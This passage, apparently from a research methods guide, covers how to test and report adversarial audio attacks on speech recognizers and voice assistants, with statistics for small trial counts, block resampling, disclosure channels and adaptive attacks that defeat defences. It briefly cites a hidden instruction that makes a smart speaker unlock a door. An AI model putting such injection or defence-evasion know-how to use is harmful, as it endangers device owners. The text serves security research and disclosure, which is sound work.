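Even the perfect match in order is uncertain, because attacks C and D differ by only two clips on the product and a repeat could easily reverse them. That would give Σ*d*² = 2 and a rank correlation of 0.9. A perfect match is also weaker evidence when the study tests fewer attacks. Two unrelated orders match exactly one time in 120 with five attacks, but one time in six with three. The set should also include attacks of varying strength, because if every attack fails on the product, there is no order to compare.

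The 2023 re-tests by Wang and colleagues used Google's cloud service as the stand-in for Google Home. The rank correlation between results on the two systems (adjusted for ties) was 0.92 for the five ways of disguising a command as noise, although success fell from 46% to 8%. It was only 0.27 for the four attacks that used adversarial audio. Both figures are rough because there were so few attacks and only ten clips of each, but they suggest that a stand-in can be a good guide for one type of attack and a poor one for another.

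### What a few trials can show

Tests on devices are slow, so the samples are often small. Suppose an attack fails in all of 10 independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (one-sided 95% bound). Researchers need 59 failures and no successes to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

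The usual error bar breaks down here. For a measured rate *r* in *n* trials, it is

*r* ± 1.96 × √( *r*(1 − *r*) / *n* )

With no successes, this gives 0% plus or minus nothing, as if the researchers were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars in tests of language models, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian method instead. The Wilson interval is

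( *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 successes in 100 trials, it runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, while the usual formula gives 4.1% to 15.9%.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. In simulations with a known true rate, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual interval contained that rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 trials, and less often with fewer trials.

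Comparisons between attacks need larger samples than people tend to expect. If one attack succeeds in 3 of 10 trials and another in 6 of 10, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if the attacks were equally good. It helps to test both attacks with the same commands and starting recordings, because researchers can then compare the results pair by pair and neither attack gets easier commands.

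Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good attacks, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 64%. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison the researchers made, including those they might otherwise leave out.

### Thousands of clips from 98 recordings

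All of these calculations assume independent trials, but the 17,243 clips in the transfer experiment by Abdullah and colleagues were far from independent. They came from only 98 recordings, and many were versions saved from the same run. If one version fails on another model, the others probably will too.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each recording yields *m* clips and the correlation between their results is *c*, then *n* clips carry about as much information as

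*n* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1)*c* )

independent ones. Here *m* is about 176. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 17,243 clips are worth about 930 independent trials, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 195.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, address the same problem in ordinary tests of speech recognition, where errors on recordings of the same speaker tend to be correlated. They group related recordings into blocks, then draw whole blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many blocks as the original data. They recalculate the result from this sample, and repeat the draw and recalculation many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

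Liu and Peng tested the block method on simulated data with 3,000 recordings in blocks of 30. When the correlation within blocks was 0.4, the method's intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 41% for intervals that treated every recording as independent. On a real collection of meetings, with 25,741 utterances in 135 blocks, the block interval was about twice as wide as the interval that assumed independence.

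For an attack study, the natural block is a starting recording and all the clips made from it. Researchers know which clips belong together, so they don't need to infer the blocks with the technique in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022). But clips from different recordings can also share a target sentence, and a study with only ten commands shows little about other commands, however many recordings it uses. Similarly, someone who wants to generalize to newly trained recognizers should count the training runs, and even Abdullah and colleagues had only nine with different seeds.

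Resampling can't help when nothing succeeded, because every new sample also contains only failures. The researchers instead have to decide what counts as an independent trial and calculate the bound from the number of those trials. If all 17,243 clips were independent, the true transfer rate would be below about 0.02%. Counting only the 1,078 pairings of recording and sentence as independent gives the earlier bound of 0.3%, and counting only the 98 recordings gives 3%. Even the 3% bound supports the conclusion that such clips rarely transfer between those models.

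### Tell the people who can fix it

A weakness in an open recognizer may affect every company that has built on it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that recipients don't usually pass reports on. So the person who finds the flaw has to notify each affected developer separately, using forms that range from 7 fields to 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it, but of these details, most forms cover only the model's name.

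Researchers who find a flaw in an open recognizer may not know which companies to notify, since few companies disclose what their products are built on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would label reports by model and send them to organizations that subscribe to that label. A company could then learn of a flaw in Whisper without telling outsiders that it uses Whisper.

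A vendor may not act on a stand-in result alone. Google's published criteria for its reward programme (Google, 2023) cover altered inputs that an attacker can use to reliably fool a security control, but exclude wrong outputs that offer no feasible path to harm. A bad transcript from an open recognizer would be unlikely to qualify. Google's newer programme for AI flaws, which pays up to $30,000 (Tech-ish, 2025), also favours demonstrated harm. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of the programme's examples, a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door.

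Separate results for each stage also help researchers report an attack to the right programme, because they show where the attack works. Google's rules for devices cover Nest speakers and displays, but flaws in its servers go to a different programme.

Researchers should also report how many trials they ran. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff write that when they can't reproduce a flaw, they don't know whether the bug report is wrong, they are making a mistake, or the flaw appears only about once in a hundred attempts. A flaw that rare has less than a 10% chance of appearing in ten tries.

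### Is a stand-in result worthless without a device?

On one view, an attack on an open recognizer matters only once someone has repeated it on a real device. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a stand-in study by Abdullah and colleagues. They concluded in 2020 that existing white-box attacks pose little threat to real assistants, because attackers rarely have a product's parameters and audio made to fool one recognizer seldom fools another. They advised researchers to concentrate on defences against attacks that already work without such access.

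That is right for claims about products but less convincing as a general rule, partly because later attacks prepared only on open models did work on Siri and Alexa, and partly because tests on products are a poor way to compare defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give an example from language models in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. In 2023, attacks prepared on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones, but they stopped working after the vendors updated some of their models. Outsiders can't tell whether the vendors fixed the weakness or just made it harder to reach.

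An open model lets other researchers try to break a defence with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider this essential, because a defence that survives such an attacker should also survive one who knows less, but not necessarily the other way round. The record of published defences supports them. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50, mostly for image recognition, that later researchers got past with attacks adapted to them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) studies the source code of thirteen defences and designs attacks for each, which would not have been possible with a closed product.

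A ranking of defences still depends on the attacks used to test them. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares attacks on the small version of Whisper, protected by retraining on attack audio or by processing the input. The defences worked much better against conventional attacks than against the paper's own. To avoid overrating a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each example by the attack that does best on it. If two attacks each fool a recognizer on 40% of clips, with no clips in common, an attacker who can use both succeeds on 80%.

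Shared tests make such comparisons easier to repeat. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which runs different attack implementations under one protocol and publishes a ranking. For speech, Olivier and Raj released their attacks as a package that others can extend.

Schwinn and colleagues want academic researchers to focus on open models, but they acknowledge that the main danger is simplified tests no longer reflecting real threats. Some image defences that resisted small, carefully limited changes failed when the colours changed. A speech defence could likewise work well on audio files but give no protection once the sound has crossed a room. It therefore makes sense to compare many defences on open recognizers, then test the best few in an assembled assistant and, if possible, on a product. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest that companies guarantee researchers access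 to fixed versions of their models for a set period, which would make product tests repeatable too.

### Wording the claim

A modest claim can still be specific. With invented numbers, the main result of a stand-in study might read:

> In March 2026, recognizer C (version 2.1) output the chosen command for 22 of 40 attack clips (55%; 95% interval 40–69%). The clips, one per command, were prepared on recognizers A and B without using C, and each was tested once as a file. When the same clips were each played once from a loudspeaker one metre away, an assistant assembled from open parts carried out 6 of the 40 commands (15%; 7–29%). It carried out 38 of the 40 when an ordinary voice spoke them at the same volume. These results show a weakness in the systems tested but do not measure the risk to any commercial assistant.

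If the researchers also tried a product and every clip failed, they could add: "None of the 40 clips worked on product D (software version 8.3) on 14 March 2026, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%." The title and abstract should also name the recognizers, because many readers will read only those.
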